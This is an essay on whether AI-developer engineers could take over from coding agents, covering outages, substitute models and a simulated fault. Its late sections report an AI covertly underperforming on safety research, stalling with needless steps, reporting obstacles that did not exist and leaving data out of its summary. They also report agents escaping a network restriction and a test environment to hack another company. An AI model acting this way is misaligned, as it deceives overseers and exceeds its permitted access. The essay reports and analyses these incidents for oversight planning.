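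Some of Anthropic's engineers think much the same. One was glad to have learned to build linked lists, a basic way of storing data that newer languages handle automatically, but did not miss doing it. Venkat Venkataramani of OpenAI expects engineers to review plans instead of code. He told Every that a short set of instructions could one day express a project that now takes millions of lines of code, with the model filling in the rest. Programming tools might show engineers only a high-level explanation of the code.

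If they are right, an engineer who can't write Python will be no worse off than today's engineers who can't write assembly.

The usual objection to comparing LLMs with compilers is that a compiler gives the same output every time it translates the same program, and an LLM does not. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) gives the example of a model asked to add error handling to a function, which might add input checks one time and only log errors the next. Even with the randomness setting at zero, a model update can change the result. Haldar replies in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* that all engineering consists of combining unreliable components.

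Haldar has a point, and identical output would not be enough anyway. In *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, Vando imagines an LLM that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and points out that engineers would still run into all the typical problems with its code. For example, if the code had a security hole, the same prompt would produce the same hole every time.

Vando thinks the real difference is that programming languages have written rules. The Java Language Specification sets out in 892 pages what Java code will do, and programmers can rely on it, but nothing similar exists for prompts in English. Keles, another programmer, long thought that LLMs made too many things up to serve as a new layer of abstraction, but accepts that this matters less as models improve. *LLMs could be, but shouldn't be compilers* argues that many different programs can satisfy the same prompt, so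 the model has to fill the gaps. For example, a program that retries failed data exports three times satisfies an instruction to retry them, but so does one that retries three thousand times and could bring down the database. A compiler doesn't have to choose the number because the programmer has already specified it in the code.

This is a serious problem for Venkataramani's forecast, since somebody who reviews only the plan does not see the choices it left open. Engineers could write more detailed plans, but *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026) argues that nobody can know all the small design decisions of a large system in advance, and that people discover part of the design while they build it. The article proposes using an LLM to help develop a small, precise language for one kind of problem (a domain-specific language, or DSL). People could then make requests in English, and the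 text in the DSL would be the authoritative description of the system. An engineer could check a page of such text much more easily than thousands of lines of Java, so the compiler comparison may hold better in future than it does now.

Programmers can also ignore machine code because a few specialists still understand it and maintain the compilers. One Anthropic engineer who made the comparison conceded that most engineers lost a deep understanding of how programs use memory when they moved to higher-level languages. Millions of programmers share a few compilers, so a specialist who fixes a fault in one fixes it for everyone who uses it. But an AI developer's codebase is private, and no outside specialists know it well enough to step in if the company's own staff can't diagnose a fault. The comparison therefore supports letting most engineers lose touch with code only if the company keeps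 some who still understand it.

The last difference is in what people keep. To change a program, a programmer edits the source code and compiles it again, so the old machine code is disposable. With agents, a company keeps the generated code and often discards the prompt. *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, an O'Reilly article from the days of Google's Bard chatbot, calls source code a "repository of determinism". People read it to find out exactly what the computer is doing, and edit it when the computer does something wrong. In July 2026, people on OpenAI's data-agent team were still looking at every proposed code change. As long as companies work like this, an engineer who has to fix something without an agent will need to read and edit the code.

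If Venkataramani is right and companies come to keep only short instructions, engineers will work much more like programmers who use compilers. But losing the agents will also be a bigger problem, because engineers will have instructions and nothing to turn them into code. Programmers have little reason to fear losing a compiler, because it is a small program that can run on an ordinary laptop. Agents as capable as those at AI developers need large data centres, and a company or a government can switch them off.

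### Using another model instead

Relying on agents would be less of a worry if they were as easy to replace as a compiler. An AI developer could go back to an older version of its own model or pay for a rival's. It could also download an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are public, and run it on its own computers.

| What goes wrong | Older version of own model | Rival's model | Open-weight model run in-house |
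|---|---|---|---|
| The newest model has a fault | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| The developer's data centres go down | No help | Helps | Helps only if it runs elsewhere |
| The government bans one developer's models | No help | Helps | Helps |
| The developer's models pass a flaw down from version to version | Probably no help | May help | May help |
| The government bans all agents | No help | No help | No help |

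If engineers at an AI developer used a rival's model to repair training code, they would have to show a competitor some of their company's most valuable secrets. This doesn't always rule out using rivals' models, since Google DeepMind has let some of its staff use Claude Code, but a developer might prefer to run a weaker open-weight model itself and keep everything in-house.

Governments sometimes act against a single supplier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports that the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove guardrails from its AI, and that the Pentagon deemed the company a supply chain risk when it refused. In *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5*, thezvi hoped that the Pentagon would end up with several AI suppliers so that it did not depend on any one, as it does with aircraft. Having several suppliers is sensible for any large user of agents, including an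 AI developer.

It would not help against an order that covered all agents, presumably including any open-weight model a developer ran itself. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause in AI development. A pause on new models would not necessarily stop anyone from using old ones. But a government worried about AI building AI might ban agents from that work at every developer at once.

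### How good the replacement would be

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which only their owners can run, by four to ten months, depending on the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the gap had averaged four months since January. The gap was equivalent to 8 points on its index of general ability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

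Later measurements of particular skills show larger gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months in September for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, and at six to seven months in October for cyber capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute had estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

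The choice of benchmarks may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for companies to prepare their models for. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, which is impressive, although Moonshot chose the benchmarks.

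A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), yaroslavvb notes that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but it scored 51 on the index used, while Claude Fable 5 already had 60. Staff at an AI developer would lose even more, because they may be using models the public can't. In August, Anthropic revealed that it had developed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026).

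A replacement model half a year behind would still be useful. Claude was already writing all of Boris Cherny's code in late 2025, so even a model about a year behind the best could probably write most of a developer's code if engineers steered it as closely as they steered models then. They would need to be good at spotting and correcting mistakes, but would not have to write everything by hand.

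A new model might also continue the old agent's work more easily than a person could. ezyang (2025) wrote that LLMs have no memory and have to rediscover everything in a system each time they run. If so, replacing one model with another loses little knowledge of the system's current state, because the old model would have had to start afresh too. The new model could also read the instructions engineers wrote for the old agent.

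A weaker model might still struggle with code that a stronger model wrote. In the experiments by Patel and colleagues, agents mostly did worse when they built on agents' code than on human code, even though nobody had swapped in weaker agents. A weaker model that had to repair a stronger one's mistakes would be much like Bainbridge's operator, who is less able than the machine and has to take over when the work is hardest.

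### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

An older version of a model is no help if it has the same flaw as the new one. Anthropic told investors that models that help produce their successors could pass on flaws to them that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* describes using AI to build AI as the core business plan in Anthropic's filing, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in June that each version of Claude might in future build the next without human involvement, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

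Suppose Claude mistakenly treats an unsafe way of storing passwords as safe. If it chooses the next Claude's training examples, the next Claude may make the same mistake, and if it also writes the tests, they may not detect it. The same problem can occur on a smaller scale. Addy Osmani, an engineer on the Claude Code team, warns in Clubic's *Un ingénieur de Claude Code alerte sur les compétences* that an agent can copy a function's error into the function's test, which then passes.

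A rival's model might not share the flaw, because another company trained it. But somebody would have to suspect a problem before asking the rival's model to look for it, and by then agents might have spread unsafe password storage through the codebase. An open-weight model would be a less independent check if its makers had trained it on Claude's answers.

Anthropic has given reasons to think its own checks could miss such a flaw. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company told investors its models may be aware of being evaluated, which significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. The company also warned that some unexpected capabilities may come to light only after a model has caused a serious incident. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026)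 reports that it also warned that AI-assisted research could outpace its ability to evaluate and safeguard new models.

None of this is evidence that an inherited flaw already exists. Companies about to sell shares commonly list many risks, and Claude does not yet build its successors alone. But if the risk is real, it is a good reason for people to keep their skill at diagnosing faults, because they could use that skill to check the agents' work even if they never had to take over.

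### Work that people could not take over anyway

Some people would say that practice is pointless because agents will soon work beyond human understanding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said early in 2026 that models might be six to 12 months away from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish. Around the same time, Cherny said Anthropic still needed engineers because somebody had to prompt the Claudes, talk to customers, coordinate with other teams and decide what to build next, according to ITPro's *Claude Code creator Boris Cherny says software engineers are 'more important'*.

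By June, another Claude was writing the prompts. Cherny said at a conference that he had been managing perhaps a few hundred agents that morning and sometimes oversaw tens of thousands. *The Man Behind Anthropic's Claude Code Hasn't Written a Line of Code* (Shibu, 2026) reports that he monitors their progress and reviews summaries of their changes. Nobody could read everything that so many agents write, even if each line were simple.

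People are still needed, since OpenAI's agents fail at most tasks that involve writing serving code. A stronger reason to keep the old skills is that staff who take over from agents could use simpler methods than the agents did. Anthropic's engineers wrote nearly all of its production code as recently as February 2025, when the company was already training some of the world's best models. If agents invent a training method that no person can follow, people could return to an older one, provided that somebody still knew how to run it. Practice would then be useful even if it never helped anyone understand the agents' latest work.

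Osmani argues that a human remains responsible for the result, however little of the work that person did. In *Own the Outer Loop*, Osmani (2026) holds that agents' work needs a person who can account for each change, explain why they think it is safe and foresee the consequences of a mistake. *The engineer of the future* (2026), based on one of his talks, describes decisions that remain with people, such as whether to ship work, block it or accept it with a known risk.

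Osmani doesn't want to return to writing everything by hand. He wrote in September that line-by-line review is going away, and that whatever replaces it has to provide the trust that reading once did. He delegates completely when little is at stake, and recently let an AI choose between three hotels with similar ratings. But he decides for himself whether software is ready to ship. Infobae's *"Deuda cognitiva", la consecuencia de ceder mucho trabajo a la IA* (2026) reports his view that an engineer who can't explain an answer, even through an agent, has lost ownership of the work.

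In *Cognitive Surrender*, Osmani explains a distinction drawn by the Wharton School researchers Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave. A person who uses AI like a calculator can still judge the result and overrule it, but a person who has stopped working out answers has no basis for overruling it. Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles designed to mislead intuition. Compared with people who had no AI, those with an assistant were right 25 percentage points more often when the assistant was right, and 15 points less often when it was wrong. Engineers checking code they know well might do better than the people in the study, but their agent would nearly always be right, which makes it easy to stop checking.

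The trouble with Osmani's argument is that making people responsible for a task does not make them able to do it. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that being in the loop is not enough to let users oversee agents, and that builders have to design ways for them to do so. French judges held Air France responsible for failing to train its pilots, but that did not help the two copilots in 2009. An engineer who approves the work of a thousand agents after reading summaries may likewise be responsible for it without being able to oversee it.

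Osmani's standard is also lower than a takeover requires. He lets engineers explain a change through their agent, so an engineer could meet the standard every day and still not know how to work if the agents were withdrawn. The argument from responsibility is a good reason to stay able to read code, question tests and recognise a dangerous change, but a much weaker reason to practise writing code. An engineer who can't explain a change can refuse to release it, which takes far less skill than rewriting it but doesn't help when the fault is in a system that is already running.

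## What would happen if the agents were withdrawn overnight

An AI developer that lost its agents overnight could probably pause its training runs and keep its main services going through the first night. The following weeks would be harder, because engineers would have to repair systems they don't understand and that may be too large for them to maintain. This is mostly a forecast, because no developer appears to have published a test of how its staff work without agents, and there seems to be no public case of a developer losing all its agents at once.

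### Which agents, for how long and with how much notice

In the mildest withdrawal, staff lose one model and go back to the one they used before. OpenAI, for example, paused internal use of a new model in July 2026. A developer can also lose all its own models at once. Four Claude models had errors at the same time during an outage one Sunday night in August, according to Hindustan Times' *Claude down*, so switching to an older version would not have been a reliable workaround. The widest withdrawal takes away every company's agents, including any open-weight model the developer runs itself.

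| What staff lose | Likely cause | Likely notice | Likely length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newest model | Company decision | Hours or days | Days to months |
| All the developer's own models | Outage | None | Minutes to a few days |
| All the developer's own models | Government order against one company | None to a few weeks | Weeks to months |
| All AI agents | Government order to every developer | None to a few weeks | Months or longer |

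Only the entry for outages rests on much experience. The others are guesses, since no government is known to have issued such an order.

An overnight withdrawal would leave a developer no time to prepare, and the agents could have done much of the preparation themselves. With two weeks' notice, the developer could have them finish or undo whatever they had started, explain the parts of the codebase that nobody understood and delete programs that nobody used. It could also stop changing its most important systems to give engineers time to learn them.

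A withdrawal would be worst if it came without notice and lasted a long time. This is most likely after a serious accident with AI, when a government or the company itself might act within hours and then take months to decide what is safe. Outages come without notice but usually end soon, and a planned law would give developers time to prepare, though it could last for years. The rest of the discussion assumes that staff lose all agents for three months without notice, while customers go on using the developer's models.

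### The four jobs on the first morning

Staff would have to stop the agents' unfinished work safely, keep customer services and security running, diagnose faults and continue development.

Even after the agents had stopped, engineers would need to make sure that the interrupted work was safe. An agent that was moving customer records to a new database may have moved only half of them, and the company could then charge some customers twice. During the August outage, one user predicted that people who had left agents working in a loop would find the work unfinished in the morning. If an interrupted task is harmless, an engineer can restart it or forget about it. But to know which tasks are harmless, someone has to know what the agents were doing when they stopped, and a large developer may have had thousands of tasks running.

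Stopping can also be slow when the agents are still running. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got around a network restriction during training. The automatic stop failed, and staff shut down the run by hand two and a half hours after they received the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had described a rule for the company's most serious alerts, under which staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The September alert may not have been in that category, but the delay is still a reason not to assume that staff can quickly do even the simplest job, which is stopping the agents.

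Customer services and security can't wait for people to relearn the work. Security would be the greater worry, because ordering AI developers to withdraw their agents would not stop criminals or foreign intelligence services from using agents. OpenAI expects models to drive most security work soon, including defence against other models. If a developer lost its agents after reaching that point, its staff would have to defend its systems against AI attacks themselves.

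Engineers can delay diagnosing a fault if they can keep the service running. Bainbridge wrote that operators need manual control skills to take over a process and stabilise it, and thinking skills to diagnose the fault. The nearest thing to manual control in software is a small set of standard actions, such as restarting a server, sending customers' requests to a different data centre or going back to the previous version of a program. These are much easier to learn than flying an aircraft by hand, so engineers will probably keep the ability to stabilise a service longer than the ability to find out what is wrong with it.

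New development can wait longest. A developer that released nothing for a month would lose money and perhaps its lead, but the pause would not break anything.

### Pausing a training run and stabilising a live service

Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown for processes that are simple and cheap to shut down. The hard cases, such as an aircraft in the air, were those that people had to stabilise because of complexity, cost or some other reason.

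Engineers can pause a training run fairly easily, because the software regularly saves the state of the model and the training process. They can later continue from the last saved state. If the software saves every half hour, the company loses at most half an hour of computing. The pause can still be expensive, because costly chips may stand idle and the model will be late.

OpenAI has shown that a developer can do this on a large scale. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

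Unlike an aircraft in flight, a live service has no passengers who would die if the company switched it off. But customers have built their own businesses on AI developers' models, so a developer would switch off its service only as a last resort. Staff would have to stabilise the service while it was running, mainly because a shutdown would be expensive.

How a process can be shut down depends on how fast the fault develops. Bainbridge thought people could do it by hand if the process could be left for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. A failure that takes only seconds needs a reliable automatic response. For failures in between, operators might "buy time" with actions they have practised so often that they hardly need to think.

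Model-serving software can fail at any of these speeds. If one overloaded server stops and its requests go to the others, they may all stop within a minute or two. But long before AI agents, companies had ordinary programs that limit requests, restart crashed servers and steer traffic away from them, and these would still work without the agents. The engineers would therefore not have to do everything manually. They could also gain time by offering customers a smaller model or switching off an optional feature.

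Shutting down would do little for security, since thieves would still want a model's weights while the service was off.

### A fault on the first night

Suppose a government order bars a developer's staff from using AI agents from midnight. At 2 a.m., failures rise from one in a thousand customer requests to one in twelve.

The cause is a change an agent made the week before. The software that serves the model used to clear each conversation from memory when the customer left, but now it keeps them all. A server takes about 12 hours to fill up and then starts refusing requests. Nobody noticed earlier because another agent was monitoring the servers and restarting any that ran short of memory. Like the automatic controllers in Bainbridge's plants, it compensated for the fault and so concealed it. It made its last restarts shortly before midnight, and the servers it had restarted at 2 p.m.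 are now full.

In the first hour, the engineer on call sees that the latest software change went out at 11 p.m. and undoes it. This is a sensible first move because recent changes cause many faults and undoing one takes little skill. The change is unrelated to the problem, but undoing it restarts every server and clears its memory, and the errors stop by 2:30. The engineer blames the 11 p.m. change and goes back to bed.

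Problems at this stage would mostly come from engineers' habit of relying on agents. An engineer who always asks an agent why requests are failing may not know which of several hundred dashboards to open, or may never have undone a change without an agent. Bainbridge raised a similar problem for operators who are highly practised with computer-generated displays and then lose them in an emergency. Undoing a change can also do harm. If the 11 p.m. version had converted customers' data to a new format, the older version might not be able to read it.

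People often get a service working again before they understand what happened to it. In July 2026, staff at OpenAI rebuilt a failed internal service, and the interrupted evaluations resumed before the company understood the wider implications of the incident. Rebuilding was a reasonable way to restore the service, but it left open the most important question, which was what had happened.

At 2:30 in the afternoon of the first day, the errors return, much worse than before, because all the servers restarted together and so fill up together. After half an hour, somebody notices that restarting helps, and the team starts restarting the servers in turn every eight hours. This is crude, but it keeps customers happy and gives the team time to diagnose the problem.

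What the team now lacks most is knowledge of how the servers have been behaving. An engineer who had followed them all week would remember that they started needing restarts on Thursday, and would look at that day's changes. But only the agents had been following the servers. The restarts may be recorded in a log, but an engineer would have to think of looking there.

If no engineer knows which change is making the software's memory fill up, the team has to search for it. If agents made 64 changes in the past week, engineers can test the version from the middle of the list and rule out half of the changes by seeing whether its memory fills up. Six such tests are enough to find the faulty change, since halving 64 six times leaves one. Each test can take 12 hours, so the search takes up to three days. A company with 64 spare servers could test every version at the same time and know by the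 next morning. AI developers own many computers, so they can sometimes make up for missing knowledge by running more tests at once.

Skill fade matters on the first day too, because someone has to suspect that the memory is at fault. Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots, who noticed nearly every faulty instrument but often couldn't work out the cause. Engineers who haven't debugged by hand for a year might have the same trouble.

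In the first week, the team finds the change and prepares to undo it, but a tester reports that this breaks a feature another agent has built since the change went out. The feature lets customers reopen an answer that was cut off, and it looks for old conversations in the servers' memory. If the team keeps the change so that the feature still works, the servers will keep filling up.

The best repair might be a single line of code that clears each conversation after ten minutes. The line is easy to write, but choosing ten minutes as the limit requires knowing what the feature is for, who uses it and whether anything else depends on it. The team lacks this knowledge, a problem known as cognitive debt. Veterans may have regained much of their old skill by the end of the week, but they still won't know why an agent designed the feature this way unless the agent wrote down its reasons.

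In the first month, the servers are running well again, but other faults remain, and the main problem is now the amount of code. By the earlier maintenance calculation, a codebase that had grown five times as fast could need more than twice the whole team's working time. Engineers fix the faults customers complain about most and leave the rest.

Security repairs are hard to postpone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that delaying Anthropic's next model helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If each repair took one hour by hand, 18,000 would take 2,250 eight-hour days, or more than nine engineers working for a year. Many of these issues were probably minor, and agents may well have found some that no person would have found or needed to fix quickly. Still, a developer without agents would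 have to choose between this kind of work and repairing its products.

After a month, some of the earlier difficulties have eased. The engineers who have restarted the servers three times a day know them very well, and they have written and debugged more code by hand than in the previous year. The amount of code, however, falls only if they delete some of it.

Most real faults would be simpler than this one, and undoing the latest change would often fix them permanently. But an AI developer with thousands of programs would have some faults like this one, and several could occur in the same week.

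### Failures that nobody notices

Everyone notices when an outage or an order takes the agents away. In the Claude outage of 29 July 2026, for instance, users got the error message "529 Overloaded". But staff may also need to take over because the agents have started doing bad work, which can go unnoticed for weeks.

Bainbridge wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously", because a gradual decline is harder for the person monitoring them to spot. Lists of what people do better than machines used to include graceful degradation, which means getting gradually worse under strain instead of failing suddenly, but she did not want computers to copy this.

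In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had been doing worse work on some safety research without saying so. The model added unnecessary preparatory steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes the company as saying that its monitors did not flag this as misbehaviour. In one case, researchers asked Astra to export data that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention the omission in its summary, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

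To measure the effect, OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks. The code did the same thing in both versions of each task, but the names, comments and documentation presented it either as safety research or as research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had shown essentially no gap.

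The problem was hard to see partly because Astra left most graded items undone in both versions, about 90 of every 100 in one and 84 in the other. A researcher who found one item undone would have learned almost nothing about whether Astra was holding back. The test tasks were evidently hard, and a drop in quality would be more noticeable on easier work. But OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff give them, so deliberate failures could easily be mistaken for ordinary ones.

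Researchers first noticed the behaviour on 20 August. One project, on detecting sabotage by models, had made no progress with Astra for days, then moved quickly when staff switched to another model. They could tell something was wrong because they had a second model for comparison. A researcher who could have done the work by hand might have recognised much sooner that the obstacles were imaginary. This is one way lost skills could delay engineers in taking over from an agent, because people who can no longer do a task themselves are slower to see that the agent is doing it badly.

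OpenAI did not find evidence that Astra was pursuing a strategy. The simplest explanation is that Astra had become too cautious about work that looked risky, such as teaching a model to evade monitoring. When researchers excluded attempts in which Astra's written reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt, the gap shrank from six percentage points to 0.75. In everyday use, Astra also rarely made an explicit decision to withhold help without telling anyone. It did so in 0.25% of staff's safety requests, though thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying the true rate may be higher.

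No human had to take over from Astra, because another model could do the work. But this kind of failure would make a later withdrawal harder. If agents have been doing poor work for months without anyone noticing, the engineers who inherit it will find the faults only after the agents have gone.

### What the outages of 2026 show

Claude has broken down often enough that its customers have had regular practice working without it. *Another Claude Outage Hits Anthropic* (IBTimes UK, 2026) cites a tracking service that counted 155 reported outages between January and late July, though many may have been minor. Anthropic's status page typically shows uptime above 99% over 90 days, which still allows almost 22 hours of downtime.

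On 24 February, the start-up founder Yuchen Jin wrote that productivity across Silicon Valley had dropped by 90% because Claude was down. This is the most quoted figure about these outages, but NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley* makes clear that Jin was joking, so it is useless as a measurement. In the same post, he wrote that he had just realised he had not typed a line of code in two months, which is better evidence, at least about him.

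During a longer outage in March, which began on a Monday and lasted into Tuesday, Gauresh Pandit, a senior developer at Meta, turned to tasks that didn't involve code because writing it by hand would have taken longer. He said he still had the skill, but that using a language model had become easier even for the simplest things, according to Highload's *«Вже не можу писати код вручну»*, which summarises a Business Insider article. Meta trains its own large AI models, so this is a tiny example of someone at an AI developer losing access to an agent.

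Pandit's decision was sensible, and it shows why short outages are a poor test. Someone who expects Claude back by Wednesday will spend Tuesday answering emails instead of coding. Even 155 such interruptions might not make anyone write and debug code by hand for a whole day, so they can't show whether people still could, and they don't keep anyone in practice.

The outages provide even less evidence about Anthropic's own engineers. On 29 July the company began investigating at 7:49 p.m. UTC and had identified the problem by 8:33. *Claude AI outage resolved* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that on 13 November it fixed a fault that prevented customers from logging in, although some services still ran poorly. Somebody evidently diagnosed these faults fairly quickly, but staff may still have had access to Claude when customers did not, and Claude may have done much of the diagnosis. Some of the faults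 also required more computers rather than engineering skill. Anthropic's Boris Cherny blamed the March outage on a surge of new users that overloaded the service.

### Developers that restricted their own agents

OpenAI's responses to its security incidents come closer to a real withdrawal. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company immediately stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored more limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed research jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. On 18 August many were still waiting for more secure systems. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had meant "great cost and delays to frontier research".

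The delays don't show how well OpenAI's engineers could work without agents. OpenAI did not say that staff had lost their coding agents, and research jobs that use a model would have stopped however well the engineers could write code. Much of the delay also came from building new safeguards.

The pause in September went further. After the agent got around the network restriction, OpenAI suspended all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and run further tests. It defined tool use broadly, and coding agents work by using tools, so taken literally the pause would also have deprived staff of their best coding agents. But staff could presumably have gone back to weaker models, which the pause did not cover. The success rates of OpenAI's agents in October also suggest that the company had hardly learned to work without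 them. A comparison of what its engineers produced before and during the pause would be useful, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one.

Anthropic has introduced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Its chief executive announced the restriction at the end of November, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for speed limits on AI that improves AI.

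The 14-day rule will not show how Anthropic would manage without agents, because staff can still use the older models during that time. They also won't lose anything they rely on, since the new model will only just have finished training. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, adds that safety, security and alignment work is exempt and that no outsider can check whether the company keeps to the rule. The exemption matters more here, because even the newest model will be available from the start for security work, which is one of the jobs that people would have to take over first.

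### Norsk Hydro's return to manual work

The best-known example of a large company that suddenly had to work without its computers is Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees. In March 2019, criminals broke into its network and encrypted its files. Hydro refused to pay the ransom. It disconnected its plants from the network and switched many of them to manual operation while it rebuilt its systems from backups, which took weeks. The BBC reported that some retired workers came back to help run production lines the old way.

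The takeover succeeded, and the company continued to make aluminium. But some plants had to stop for a time, others ran more slowly, and the company lost tens of millions of dollars.

Hydro had two advantages that an AI developer might lack. It still had people, some of them retired, who had run the lines by hand. The lines had also changed little, so what those people remembered still applied. An AI developer could also ask former engineers to come back, but if agents had rebuilt the serving software since they left, they would have to learn the new system first, however good they were at debugging.

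Hydro's computers also mostly supported a physical process that people could see. A worker at an aluminium press can look at the metal coming out, whereas a server's memory fills up with no visible sign. The example is therefore encouraging for a developer that loses its agents this year, while most of its senior staff can remember writing the code themselves, but less relevant to one that loses them in ten years.

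### Whether output would fall below its old level

A developer that lost its agents overnight could work more slowly than it did before it had them, because it would have far more code to maintain and its engineers would be out of practice. It could also work faster than it did then, because it would have more staff and tools.

A rough calculation shows what matters. Take a team that had ten engineers before agents, half of whose time went on maintenance, so that five engineers' worth of work was left for new projects. The team now has 15 engineers. Its maintenance has doubled and would keep ten engineers busy at the old speed. If people now work at 80% of their old speed, because they are rusty and don't know the code, the 15 can do as much as 12 could before. Ten of the 12 go on maintenance, which leaves two for new projects instead of five. In general:

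work left for new projects = number of engineers × their speed − maintenance

| Situation | Engineers | Speed compared with before agents | Maintenance, in engineers at the old speed | Left for new projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 10 | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| Just after losing agents | 15 | 80% | 10 | 2 |
| After getting the old speed back | 15 | 100% | 10 | 5 |
| After abandoning two-fifths of the maintenance, still rusty | 15 | 80% | 6 | 6 |

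The numbers are invented, but many others would lead to the same conclusion. When maintenance takes most of a team's time, a small loss of speed causes a much larger proportional loss of new work. In the example, working 20% more slowly cuts new work by 60%, from five engineers' worth to two. For the same reason, abandoning old code can help more than retraining. The team gets slightly more new work done if it gives up two-fifths of its maintenance and stays 20% slower than if it regains its full speed and keeps maintaining all its code.

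The earlier estimate that Anthropic would fall to about 60% of its present pace of progress was probably optimistic, because it left out this extra maintenance and any loss of skill. How far below 60% the company would fall depends on how much of its code it could stop maintaining, and Anthropic hasn't published anything that would show how much that is.

"Before agents" is also a vague standard. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares how much code each engineer now ships per quarter with the average for 2021 to 2025, but the company already had an agent during the last year of that period.

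Some of what agents have built would still be useful after they were withdrawn. Good tests would still find mistakes, and a program that launches experiments automatically would still save a researcher an hour. The developer would also have many more chips than it had in 2024. With these tools and chips, a small number of good researchers might improve models faster than they did before agents, even while the engineers who maintain the company's products got less done than they used to.

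How much the developer could shut down would depend partly on whether its competitors had also lost their agents. If an order had taken agents away from every AI company, the developer's customers would have nowhere better to go, so it could switch off half its features and spend three months learning its own code. If only this developer had lost its agents, it would be under pressure to keep everything running and keep releasing new models, with the same few people who had to find out why the servers were filling up.

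## Ways to keep the ability to take over

Engineers at AI developers could probably keep much of their debugging skill by spending a few per cent of their working time on regular practice and occasional drills. Practice would help less with their knowledge of systems that agents built, and it would not shrink the codebase. To address both problems, a developer would have to identify the programs it can't do without and keep them small enough for people to understand. These conclusions are mostly inferred from other fields, chiefly aviation, and even in those fields it is unclear how well the remedies work.

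### The 1983 remedies, applied to code

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If a company found that laughable, she wrote, it would have to provide simulators. At an AI developer, hands-on control would mean engineers fix a few real bugs each week without an agent. This practice mainly preserves their skill. It also teaches them something about the programs they fix, but not enough to know a whole codebase that agents keep rewriting.

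Simulators should work better for software than for power stations. Bainbridge warned that nobody can rehearse unknown faults on a plant simulator, because it contains only the faults its makers know about. A copy of a program also contains the bugs that nobody has found yet, and engineers can break the copy without harming customers. However, some faults appear only under the load of millions of real users, which the copy lacks.

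She also thought that people need a moving simulation to practise on faults that show up as changes over time. In the earlier example, servers took 12 hours to run out of memory. Organisers could fit that fault into an hour by giving the copies a twelfth of the memory.

Bainbridge wanted operators to be trained in general strategies because nobody can rehearse every fault. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. For an engineer, these strategies include testing the version halfway through a list of recent changes to narrow down which change caused a fault, and comparing a broken server with a healthy one. Such strategies partly make up for missing knowledge because they work even on systems the engineer has never seen.

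Her most demanding suggestion was that if people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods they can follow, at a speed they can follow, even if that is not the most efficient way to do the job. Agents could make small changes in a plain style and wait until a person had understood each one. This would preserve people's knowledge of the system better than practice would, and agents would write less code. But the developer would lose much of the speed it wanted from agents.

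An easier precaution is to keep some basic instruments. Bainbridge reported a suggestion that control rooms should wire the displays for their main readings directly to the plant and use computer displays only for detail. An AI developer could keep one page of graphs that works without agents and that everyone on call knows how to read. A graph of server restarts would have shown the engineer in the example where to look on the first night.

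### Manual flying at airlines

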